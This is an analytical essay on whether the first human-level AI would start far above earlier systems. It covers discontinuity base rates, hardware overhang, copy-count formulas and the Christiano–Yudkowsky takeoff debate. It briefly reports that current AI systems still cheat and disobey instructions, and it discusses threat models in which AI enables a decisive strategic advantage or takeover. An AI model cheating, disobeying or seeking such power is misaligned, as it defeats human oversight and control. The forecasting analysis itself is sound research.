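# Starting high: would the first human-level AI arrive far above earlier systems?

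## What it would mean for human-level AI to start high

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do the intellectual work of a capable person across most fields. Many researchers and companies call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they draw the line in different places. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and how far the first one would surpass earlier systems. It might be slightly better than the system its makers finished a few months earlier, expensive to run, and scarce. Or it might start far above every earlier system because it is much more capable, runs in millions of copies, works many times faster than a person, or costs less than any human wage.

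The term "starting high" comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page that AI Impacts published in February 2018 and revised until May 2020. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop.

How far the first human-level AI starts above earlier systems is a separate question from how fast AI improves afterwards. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) study the pace of improvement in a scenario where AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, compressing years of advances into months or less. The first human-level system could start only slightly above earlier systems and then improve very fast, or start far above them and hardly improve at all. People easily confuse a high start with fast improvement because both look like sudden change from outside.

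### Why the height matters

Developers learn how to make AI safe largely by studying the systems they already have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, explicitly relies on this. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will make no large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This would let DeepMind test its methods on each generation, find the flaws that appear only as capabilities rise, and plan for the next few steps up in scale. If a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, Shah, Irpan and colleagues think it very likely that "there will be some major problem that we failed to foresee". Their assumption doesn't limit progress per calendar year. Ten small steps in twelve months would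 satisfy it but leave people very little time between steps.

OpenAI has moved towards the same view. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to picture AGI as a discontinuous moment, which is why it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now treats the first AGI as one point along a series of ever more useful systems, and it releases them step by step to learn from each. In September 2026 OpenAI sounded more worried, forecasting "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" over the next few years if development stays on its current path. The two positions are compatible, since a series can contain big steps, but the bigger a step is, the less OpenAI can learn about the next system from the last one.

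The other worry is that a large jump could concentrate power. AI Impacts argues that such a jump makes it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody else can stop the party that holds it. The group also argues that a jump makes a single all-important moment of deployment more likely. Katja Grace, a researcher there, began collecting the arguments to find out whether advanced AI would let a few people or systems take over the world. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) thought a takeover was possible without such a jump, but less likely.

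### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a jump in progress a discontinuity when a single advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. It measures the jump's size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated substantially in 2020, gives an example of measuring a discontinuity in years of progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group ignores discontinuities under ten years, calls those of 10 to 100 years moderate, and calls longer ones large. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear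 enough that the new point plainly falls outside it.

Ten years is a demanding threshold. The 2018 page illustrates the idea with chess programs, whose ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. That jump looks dramatic on a graph but is still well short of ten years.

In 2018 the group had verified about five such jumps and spoke of an "extremely low base rate". By April 2020 it had examined 38 trends, of which 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years and 12 contained at least one that was both large and robust. Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". A separate tally, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that a third of those would pass a stricter test for large and robust jumps, which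 would leave 4 in 50.

These figures are probably higher than the rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They also measure how often a trend jumped at some point in its history, whereas the question about AI is whether one particular new entry will be the jump. The more useful number for that question is that 1.4% of new data points in the average trend were large, robust discontinuities. "Extremely low" is therefore still a fair description of the chance that a particular entry will be a jump, though it was too strong for the chance that a trend contains one at all.

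### The argument for starting high

AI Impacts deliberately leaves jumps from zero out of all these counts, because every measure that starts at zero has one and hardly any of them are interesting. For example, when a factory made the first Xootr, a brand of scooter, the number of Xootrs in the world went from zero to one. Measured in years of past progress, that jump is infinite.

The argument for starting high begins from that exclusion. A new kind of thing does more than raise the count of itself from zero to one. The first roller coaster also took "most joy caused by a roller coaster" from zero to some positive amount. How large do such first values tend to be? The base rate can't say, since the survey left them out. And some of them are large. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast nor high, but it was already 40 feet wide. Nobody began with a flying machine one atom across, or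 one slightly bigger than an albatross, and worked upwards. Hardly anyone cares about the width of flying machines. Still, if a measure that nobody cares about can start high, perhaps one that matters can too, and human-level AI might take some important quantity from zero straight to a great deal. (With no earlier progress to compare against, "a great deal" here has to mean a great effect on society.)

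AI Impacts then lists reasons why AI might be a special case. It would be an unusually new kind of thing, so it may introduce measures on which nothing has scored before. Fully developed AGI would have an enormous effect, so perhaps even the crudest working version would have a large one. And perhaps AGI cannot work at all without working well, just as half a word processor is useless for word processing. The group says it does not understand the reasons for this last claim well enough to explain them.

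That last claim also looks wrong now. Partial general ability has turned out to be quite useful, and AI systems that work badly in many ways are widely used. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. They also report that these systems still cheat, disobey instructions and fail at some tasks entirely.

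### The reply

AI Impacts argues that measures which start high tend to be unimportant, because when people care about an outcome, they have usually pursued it by other means already, and a broader measure of it has a history. For example, if AGI arrived with a new trait strong enough to transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have long measured, would have to leap as well.

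The aeroplane is an example of this. There was no earlier trend in its width because nobody had wanted width. People had long used horses, ships and trains to travel farther in a day, and the first aeroplanes, which flew only a few hundred feet, did not increase that distance.

The reply brings the question back under the base rate, which had seemed not to apply to zero-to-one cases. It does not rule out jumps in broad measures. How reassuring this is depends on how rarely such measures jump, and the evidence weakly favours the group's view. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend in product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 per trend in all the others. Nuclear weapons jumped thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight of explosive, but the survey could not establish that they were cheaper for a given amount of destruction. However, at most eight of the 38 trends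 tracked anything like value after costs, which is a small sample, and AI Impacts concedes that it may have failed to look properly at how very unusual technologies affect very broad measures.

It also makes two smaller points. First, if an ideal AGI would be far cleverer than a person, then people prove that lesser general intelligences can exist and function. Second, people reached human-level intelligence without quickly going on to something far superior, though the usual explanation is that the physical limits of their brains held them back.

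The group's verdict was that probably no technology starts high on any interesting measure, and that AGI does not seem especially likely to be an exception. It named three findings that would make it take the argument more seriously:

- a flaw in its reasoning that a high start on an interesting measure must show up as a jump in a broader one, for instance a counterexample;
- historical data in which technologies of great eventual value tended to start high or to cause jumps;
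- further arguments that AGI in particular is likely to start high.

Grace's 2020 survey changes the historical finding only a little, since the extra jumps she found are mostly in features. The best-known candidate for a further argument is hardware overhang, the idea that enough hardware to run many powerful systems will already exist when someone first writes the software.

### Training, running and copying a model

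Whether human-level AI would start high depends partly on how these systems work. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, consists mostly of a huge set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. Computers feed the model text, compare its predictions with what came next, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts problems, and the computers adjust it according to whether the attempts succeeded. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Engineers count the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and call computing power "compute".

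Inference means running the finished model. Its parameters no longer change, but every answer still takes compute. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 900-word memo is roughly 1,200 tokens. It normally writes them one at a time, each depending on those before it. More hardware can speed up each step, up to a point, but the steps must still happen in sequence.

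A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. Because the model is a file, its owner can load it onto as many machines as are available. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the owner can duplicate a system's memory along with its code. An employer who has to train each human recruit separately could instead staff a department by copying one trained instance, provided there is enough hardware to run the copies.

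### Four things that can be high

"High" can refer to at least four quantities: how able each copy is, how many copies run, how fast each one works, and how much a unit of its work costs. Earlier writing already distinguishes some of these. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, separates a mind that is merely faster than ours, a mind made of many smaller ones, and a mind that can do what people in practice cannot. AI Impacts (2014) considers cost, asking whether a machine that reproduced one person's behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would count as human-level.

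More recent forecasts tend to lump these quantities together. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI whose training hardware could later run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He assumes great ability and makes separate claims about number and speed, and any one of the three could be wrong even if the others were right.

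An invented example shows how much they can differ. A company has 12,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour to run, and could build one of three systems. A human-equivalent here is the amount of AI work that matches one person's output on tasks the AI can do.

| System | Ability of each copy | Chips per copy | Copies | Speed against a person | Human-equivalents | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
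| Alder | Better than leading specialists | 3,000 | 4 | Half | 2 | $12,000 |
| Birch | Competent office worker | 1 | 12,000 | Equal | 12,000 | $2 |
| Cedar | Competent office worker | 600 | 20 | 30 times | 600 | $40 |

Alder is high on ability and low on everything else. Birch is high on number and cheap, but a chain of reasoning that takes a person a year still takes Birch a year, unless someone can split it into parts. Cedar would finish that chain in about twelve days, with a far smaller workforce than Birch's and at twenty times the price. The columns are not independent: the hourly cost of the hardware, divided by the number of copies times their speed, gives the cost of an hour's work. Ability isn't in that formula. It determines what the hour is worth. (It isn't really one number either, since Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks already.)

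Whether price matters depends on the concern. AI Impacts considers human-level ability at any price the relevant concept for whether an AI might seize resources illicitly, and four copies of Alder could be enough to do that. To affect wages and economic growth, the AI's price has to fall to that of a person, so Alder would replace almost nobody at $12,000 an hour.

The same goes for forecasts of a vast AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at running costs comparable to today's. If the first expert-level system cost a thousand times as much to run, the low end of their estimate would fall to a few thousand researchers, about as many people as the leading companies already employ.

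## The argument from late software and abundant hardware

The idea of a hardware overhang grew out of older forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. From the 1980s on, several researchers estimated how much computing the human brain does, extended the trend in computer prices to find when a machine that powerful would be cheap, and predicted human-level AI for about that time or soon after. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out this reasoning in two premises. The first is that exponential improvement in hardware will, within several decades, make it inexpensive to buy more processing power than the brain has. The second is that people will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. It follows that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

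Critics mostly attacked the second premise. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right. Their answer covers both when the first human-level AI would arrive and how capable it would be on arrival.

### Waiting for a machine as powerful as a brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina's nerve cells detect edges and movements at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's job would have to carry out a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec expected machines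 of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

He also had to explain why AI had disappointed for so long, and he blamed a lack of money. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because more research groups were sharing scarce funds. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and by 1998 machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

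Others relied on the same trend. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) largely used it to predict, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

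The obvious objection is that having good hardware doesn't mean having the software. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thought that the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms and that "no-one has come close to finding them yet". He therefore considered the hardware trend a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. Even though Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) thought human-level AI had a good chance of leading to an intelligence explosion, they didn't assume that hardware trends determine progress in software.

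Some of the people who extrapolated from hardware had already partly conceded the point. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated the price of a machine with the brain's computing power, but he called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and thought it might take between one and fifty years. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so that thinking machines would appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. That would leave surplus computing power when the software finally worked.

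### What happens to the surplus

In a 2010 blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*, Anders Sandberg summarised the argument he and Carl Shulman made about this surplus. (By a singularity he means an intelligence explosion.) Suppose hardware is the limit, so that researchers know roughly how to write the program but are waiting for a computer big enough to run it. Somebody will build the system as soon as any project can afford it, probably on the future equivalent of a leading supercomputer or of Google's servers. Such a machine has little power left over for a second copy. Running more copies requires more hardware, so growth at the start is no faster than Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar.

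Now suppose that software is the limit. Computers surpass the brain's computing power and keep improving while AI researchers are still missing an idea. When somebody finds it, a project can buy far more computing power than one copy of the AI needs. It can immediately use the rest to run many copies, or a faster or bigger version.

On this argument, doubts about software are little reason to relax, because each year they delay human-level AI adds to the hardware available when it arrives. Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gentle arrival, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth. Chalmers, for example, saw software as the obstacle and said that human-level AI before about 2040 would surprise him, so by this reasoning he should have expected many AI systems when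 it did come.

Sandberg thought it would be dangerous for AI to arrive late and suddenly. After decades of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared. Developers would have little time to make the systems docile, and the advantage of moving first would tempt them to skimp on safety. One remedy he considered was to speed up AI software so that it arrives while hardware is still scarce, but he presumed that if this were easy, somebody would have done it. Another was to slow Moore's law, but he doubted that anyone would want to. He also considered speeding up brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, because he thought hardware might be its main limit. But if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, surplus hardware would build up in that case too.

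### Why software might come late

The argument needs a reason to expect software to lag behind hardware. Shulman and Sandberg examined how far better hardware had helped AI in different fields. The link was weak in many of them, though faster machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. Software improvements often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

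Sandberg's explanation is that AI research has serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that must be done one after another. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and researchers can't move on from an experiment until they have its results. He thinks 10,000 people working for one year would probably not make more progress than 1,000 people working for ten.

*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, more recently illustrated the same limit with a robot factory. Somebody has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, and the factory will probably need several rounds of this before it becomes more productive. Extra staff can't remove the waiting, though an accurate simulator of the production line might, by letting them run many tests at once. AI developers can't skip the sequence by trying everything, either. Epoch AI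 points out that a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, far too many even to store.

Moravec's history weakens the case that hardware matters little. If AI programs ran at 1 MIPS until 1990, they gained almost nothing from the growth in hardware for half of the forty years that Shulman and Sandberg considered. Slow progress in those years is therefore no evidence that more computing power wouldn't have helped.

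The serial bottleneck also weakens part of Sandberg's conclusion. It is a reason to expect that software will come late, and therefore that many copies will run on the first day. But if ten times as many researchers can't do ten years' work in one year, a thousand AI researchers who appear overnight will have to wait for experiments too. Their owner could run fewer of them at higher speed, which would shorten the thinking but not the experiments. So the evidence supports a high start better than it supports the nearly instant explosion that Sandberg feared would follow.

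### Counting the copies

A short formula gives the number of copies. Let C be the compute available to the system's owner when the software arrives, in FLOP per second, and let c be the compute that one human-equivalent copy needs to work at human speed. The owner can run

N = C / c

copies. Call the moment when a project can just afford one copy "parity", so that C = c and N = 1. If the project's budget stays the same and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every d years, then software that arrives T years after parity gives

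N = 2^(T/d).

Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software comes twenty years after parity. That is ten doublings, so N is about 1,000. If the software comes at parity, N is 1. The software could also come before parity, when N is, say, one tenth. The owner could then run a single copy at a tenth of human speed, much like the "literally slow" artificial being that Vinge mentioned as a far-fetched possibility.

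The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Years from parity to software | Copies if power per dollar doubles every 4 years | Every 2 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 32 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30 | 180 | 33,000 | 1 billion |

The early forecasters disagreed about this rate. Solomonoff assumed that costs would halve every four years, while Moravec thought computer performance was doubling every twelve months by the late 1990s. After a twenty-year wait, Solomonoff's rate would give 32 copies and Moravec's about a million.

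Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the brain's computing power cost $10 million in 1985. A project with $100 million could have bought ten such machines then, and at the rate of progress he assumed, it could buy about 10,000 forty years later. In an afterthought, he suggested that one big machine would be a better purchase than many small ones. Human scientists communicate through the narrow channel of language, whereas the parts of a single machine could share everything in full detail, so its scientific output should increase by a much larger factor than its capacity. If he was right, N is too low a measure of what the surplus could do.

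The formula also shows where Sandberg overstated his case. N depends on the wait after parity, and a late date doesn't guarantee a long wait. If brains do far more computing than Moravec thought, parity comes late, and software written soon afterwards would arrive late with no hardware to spare. If chips stop improving near parity, a long wait adds only as much hardware as factories can make and projects can afford. And if software improves in many small, useful steps, developers will use the growing hardware along the way. One can therefore consistently expect a late and smooth arrival if one is also pessimistic about hardware or expects software to improve gradually.

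### Bostrom's use of the idea

If computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, there will be a huge stock of cheap hardware to run the software once it is finished. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, call this surplus a "computing overhang". They think AI systems could quickly outnumber people and might run thousands or millions of times faster.

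Those are much bigger numbers than the 1,000 copies in the example. With doublings every two years, a project that could run only one copy at parity would have to wait about 66 years before it could run eight billion. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reach eight billion sooner because they imagine copies spreading across all the world's hardware, a far larger C than any one project's machines. The speed and the number of copies they claim also draw on the same hardware. A copy that runs a thousand times faster needs something like a thousand times the hardware, which leaves less for other copies.

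In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's main concern is how quickly a human-level system would become a far superior one. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group guide to the book's chapter on this question, gives his equation: the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. Hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project might grow a hundredfold or more by buying more of it. Knowledge could too, because a system that reads fast could absorb the whole internet.

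Bostrom's argument is about improvement after human-level AI arrives, rather than how capable the AI is when it arrives. With surplus hardware, the difference depends on when the owner acquires the chips. The system starts high if its developer rents 10,000 machines before switching it on, but starts low and rises fast if the developer rents them a month later.

The argument requires the software to arrive more or less all at once. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could be very low if a single last key insight comes when everything else is ready. One comment under the *Superintelligence 6* guide objects that this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could make the same argument about any project. Another commenter imagines an approach so unlike its predecessors that it doesn't work at all until it is complete, but concedes that this leaves the software's sudden success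 unexplained. I find no good answer to that in the early literature on overhang. Idle hardware multiplies the effect of a sudden software breakthrough, but it is no reason to expect the breakthrough to be sudden.

### One word with several meanings

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. If the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful system is very expensive, so it stays rare.

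Usage has not settled on that definition. People who write about AI use "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang" for at least four things:

- hardware to run many copies, which is AI Impacts' sense;
- room to enlarge the biggest training runs quickly, for instance after a pause in training during which chips kept improving;
- enough hardware for human-level AI if somebody had ideal software;
- room for better algorithms to get much more intelligence out of the compute that built the first human-level system.

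The same situation can be an overhang in one sense and not in another. If a company spends all the money it can raise on training the first human-level system, and each copy needs only a handful of chips to run, the company can run a great many copies even though it can't afford a larger training run.

Of the four, "enough hardware given ideal software" is the least useful. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware might be enough for human-level AI, so no forecast or decision depends on whether that much exists. A more useful question is how likely it is that developers are only one or two discoverable insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than today's largest training runs use.

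For the question of starting high, the relevant sense of "overhang" is hardware available to run copies of the AI. Many readers will take the word to mean something else, so it seems better to avoid using it on its own, or to define it each time. Reserving it for room to enlarge training runs would give it a meaning that forecasters can estimate, but would exclude the surplus that Shulman and Sandberg wrote about.

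### Is the brain a useful yardstick?

N depends on c, the compute that one copy needs, and the early forecasters estimated c from the brain. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines where most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The two minorities differed by a factor of ten million, or more than 46 years of progress at one doubling every two years. An error of half that many years would eliminate the twenty-year surplus in the example.

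c depends on the program that people actually write, so a better measurement of the brain wouldn't determine it. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, and he thought it was probably too little to simulate the neurons themselves. If the first human-level program needed a thousand times his figure and arrived twenty years after his date for parity, the available hardware would run about one copy. A program that needed less computation than the brain would leave surplus hardware even if it arrived on that date. Brain estimates may give a rough idea of when human-level AI becomes feasible, but they are a weak basis for predicting how many copies would run on the first day.

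The yardstick also leaves out training. Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes that running the first system is what strains its makers' budget. If training takes far more hardware than running, the machines that trained the system can run many copies as soon as they finish, even when the software comes no later than the hardware. In 1998 Moravec described such an arrangement, in which factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's computer, would train programs that the manufacturer then copied into large numbers of robots. Omitting training is a serious gap in the 2010 argument, because training could produce a high start without late software.

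### Can the hardware change hands quickly?

The other half of the formula, C, is the compute that the system's owner can get, which may be far less than the world's total. AI Impacts' account of overhang reflects this by requiring that people be able to divert the hardware to AI as soon as the software exists.

Most hardware already has a use. Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but he didn't expect anyone to devote one to AI. Physicists needed them for simulations, and it made no sense to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for less. By his reasoning, owners would switch hardware to AI only when a copy's work was worth more than the machine's existing work. This is an obstacle if the software comes early, but it matters much less in the case that worried Sandberg,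 where the software comes after a long delay. Each copy would then be cheap to run, and its work could still be worth a person's wage.

Some machines would be unsuitable at any price. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, matched a 3-million-MIPS machine at chess, but Moravec put its general-purpose power at only a thousand MIPS. Memory can also be a limit. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, and fast processors with too little memory would run fewer copies than their speed suggests. Adding up every chip in the world would therefore overestimate C.

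The *Superintelligence 6* guide notes that a spike in demand from AI could raise hardware prices and so lead the industry to expand its capacity quickly. Until the new factories opened, though, a developer with a fixed budget would get fewer copies than at the old price. A developer that already owned chips could load the new software onto them the same day. So a small team with a brilliant idea but little money would get much less from the world's surplus hardware than a company with large data centres of its own.

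## Why gradual scaling would leave less hardware idle

The main reply to Shulman and Sandberg is that AI developers run the best software they have on all the hardware they can pay for, rather than leaving computers idle while they look for something better. When human-level software arrives, the machines that could run it will already be running something almost as good. The new software may still run as a great many copies, but that won't make much difference because its predecessor did too.

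### What the machines were doing the day before

AI Impacts gives this reply to an argument it calls "deployment scaling". According to that argument, AI systems are so easy to copy that a huge number of AGIs could exist soon after somebody builds the first, which would suddenly increase the total amount of intelligence outside human brains.

AI Impacts answers that for nearly every product, the first unit takes years of effort and the rest are cheap. Software is the extreme case because copying it doesn't even require a factory. If cheap copying caused jumps, new software would cause them all the time. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it only replaces a slightly worse audio player.

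Suppose H is the compute available for running AI, and the old system does *a* units of work per unit of compute while the new one does *b*. Switching to the new system on the same machines raises total work from aH to bH, a factor of b/a, which doesn't depend on H. If the old system does 95% as much work per chip as the new one, the factor is 1/0.95, a gain of about 5%, whether the owner can run ten copies or ten million.

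| Predecessor's work per unit of compute, against the newcomer's | Total work rises by a factor of | Extra human-equivalents if the newcomer has 1,000 | If it has 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 900 | 900,000 |
| None | No finite number | 1,000 | 1 million |

The absolute gain grows with the number of copies, and the work of 50,000 extra people is worth a lot of money. But a rival with as many machines running the old software would have the equivalent of 950,000 people to the leader's million, so the lead would hardly be decisive.

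AI Impacts accepts that the bottom row is possible. If somebody had written human-level software in 2018, it would have been so much better than what the world's computers were doing that it might have spread quickly to many of them. But the software itself would already have been a jump. The group thinks copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, but finds it hard to see how copying could produce one.

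The calculation assumes that both systems run on the same machines. Suppose the earlier system ran on only a fifth of the suitable chips, because the rest were worth more in other uses, and the new system ran on all of them. Total AI work would then rise 5.3 times. But a 5% improvement would cause that only if the owners of the other four-fifths were all close to switching already. Some might be, but jobs differ so much in what they pay that owners would more likely switch a few at a time as the software improved.

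The audio player comparison is misleading about the speed of adoption. AI Impacts adds that people adopt a new player slowly because they already have one that works, but an AI company that runs its models in data centres can replace the old model with the new one in a day. That makes the 5% arrive sooner without making it larger.

### Training and running

AI Impacts calls a second argument "train vs. test". Developers use compute to search for a good design, train a particular system, and then run it. People tend to assume that the search takes far more compute than the training, and the training far more than the running. On that assumption, anyone with enough compute to find the design can train it quickly and then run vast numbers of copies, even if the software isn't late.

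AI Impacts replies, as before, that the previous system came out of nearly as large a search and that its owner could also run vast numbers of copies of it. The group is less sure of this reply here, and thinks it may have missed a stronger form of the argument.

One candidate is that chips busy with training aren't running the predecessor, so finishing the training frees them. How much this adds depends on how a company divides its hardware. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is a roughly even split between research and training on one side and serving users on the other. Suppose a company with that split finished a human-level system and moved every research chip over to running it. Twice as many chips would now be running AI, each doing 5% more work, so total output would rise 2.1 times. It would have to stop developing its next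 model to do this, and it could have done the same with the last one. (The absolute number of copies is another matter, and depends on how much more compute training takes than running.)

### Developers who already spend what they can

All this assumes that a slightly worse predecessor exists. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reason to expect one in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will get the worse version working first. He also thought that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much.

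Suppose a company can raise the money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AGI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short summary from the same year, he says this kind of reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

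AI Impacts makes a similar argument about hardware. If using more hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using enormous amounts by the time their systems reach any given level of ability. It would be odd to leave such a cheap improvement until last. Ability would jump only if the opportunity to make these gains appeared suddenly.

On Christiano's view, the first human-level system would be only a small step above the systems just before it, but it could still astonish someone from 2018. He calls the takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and he expects weaker AI to have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

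Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AGI could arrive abruptly, wrote a running reply to Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* in September 2021 and then debated him online. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) come closest to the question of starting high when they discuss Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than earlier ones, but thought it still wasn't useful. He argued that a jump depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after that version would have a very large impact, and that they usually build it somewhat before. He expected a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last.

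Yudkowsky summarized Christiano's argument as saying that progress in the board game Go was sharp because DeepMind suddenly poured in money, and that this can't happen with AGI because by then everybody is "already spending what they can afford". Christiano agreed that his view predicts this. He guessed that the relevant spending was perhaps $1 billion a year in 2021 and imagined it growing until the supply of skilled people was the main limit.

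Spending has moved strongly in the direction he predicted. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Yudkowsky had imagined an exciting result leading a company's board to commit fully and spend $100 million on scaling the AI. That is about 0.2% of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

A company that uses every chip it can afford could still make its largest training run several times larger by cancelling everything else. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But a company learns how to do the large run well from those experiments, so it would probably cancel them only when it was unusually confident in a result. I take this as a reason to expect an occasional step of a few times the usual size.

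### The first steps of a technology

Perhaps smooth progress is typical only of mature technologies. Airliners change modestly from year to year, but the step from gliders to powered flight was large. Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these "weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower".

Yudkowsky makes the same point with nuclear reactors. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the one before. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction grows 22,000-fold if the multiple is 1.001 but shrinks to a 22,000th of its size if it is 0.999. A tiny difference in the reactor's design determines whether the reaction grows or shrinks. Yudkowsky uses this example for AI that improves itself, so it bears more on how fast AI would improve after human level than on how high it would start. But it shows that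 a smooth change in a machine can produce an abrupt change in what the machine does.

When Christiano, Ngo and colleagues returned to the Wright brothers later that month, Christiano argued that hardly anybody had been trying to build aeroplanes because the first ones would be nearly worthless and would need a great deal of improvement before they mattered. He reasons that it generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and that the larger the returns, the more people are already working on it. Big jumps should therefore come mostly from neglected fields and start from a low level of usefulness.

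Yudkowsky accepted that valuable things often take a lot of work. He said the conclusion needs further premises: that AGI costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit. He doubted that research teams gain much from growing beyond 50 core people. By 2026, Christiano looks right about the spending, but budget figures can't settle whether a tenth of the money buys much of the benefit.

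Human-level AI also may not come early in the development of a technology. If it is a larger and better-trained language model, it comes late in the development of a mature one. If it depends on a new principle, it could be the first system of its kind. Even then, methods based on new principles often start out worse than the refined methods they eventually replace, and need years of detailed work to catch up.

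### A new method on busy machines

Gradual scaling keeps hardware from standing idle, but it doesn't ensure that developers use the hardware well. Suppose every suitable chip is already running the best available AI, and somebody finds a method that gets ten times as much work out of each. Then b/a is 10, and total output rises tenfold. Heavy investment makes the absolute effect larger because the method improves more chips.

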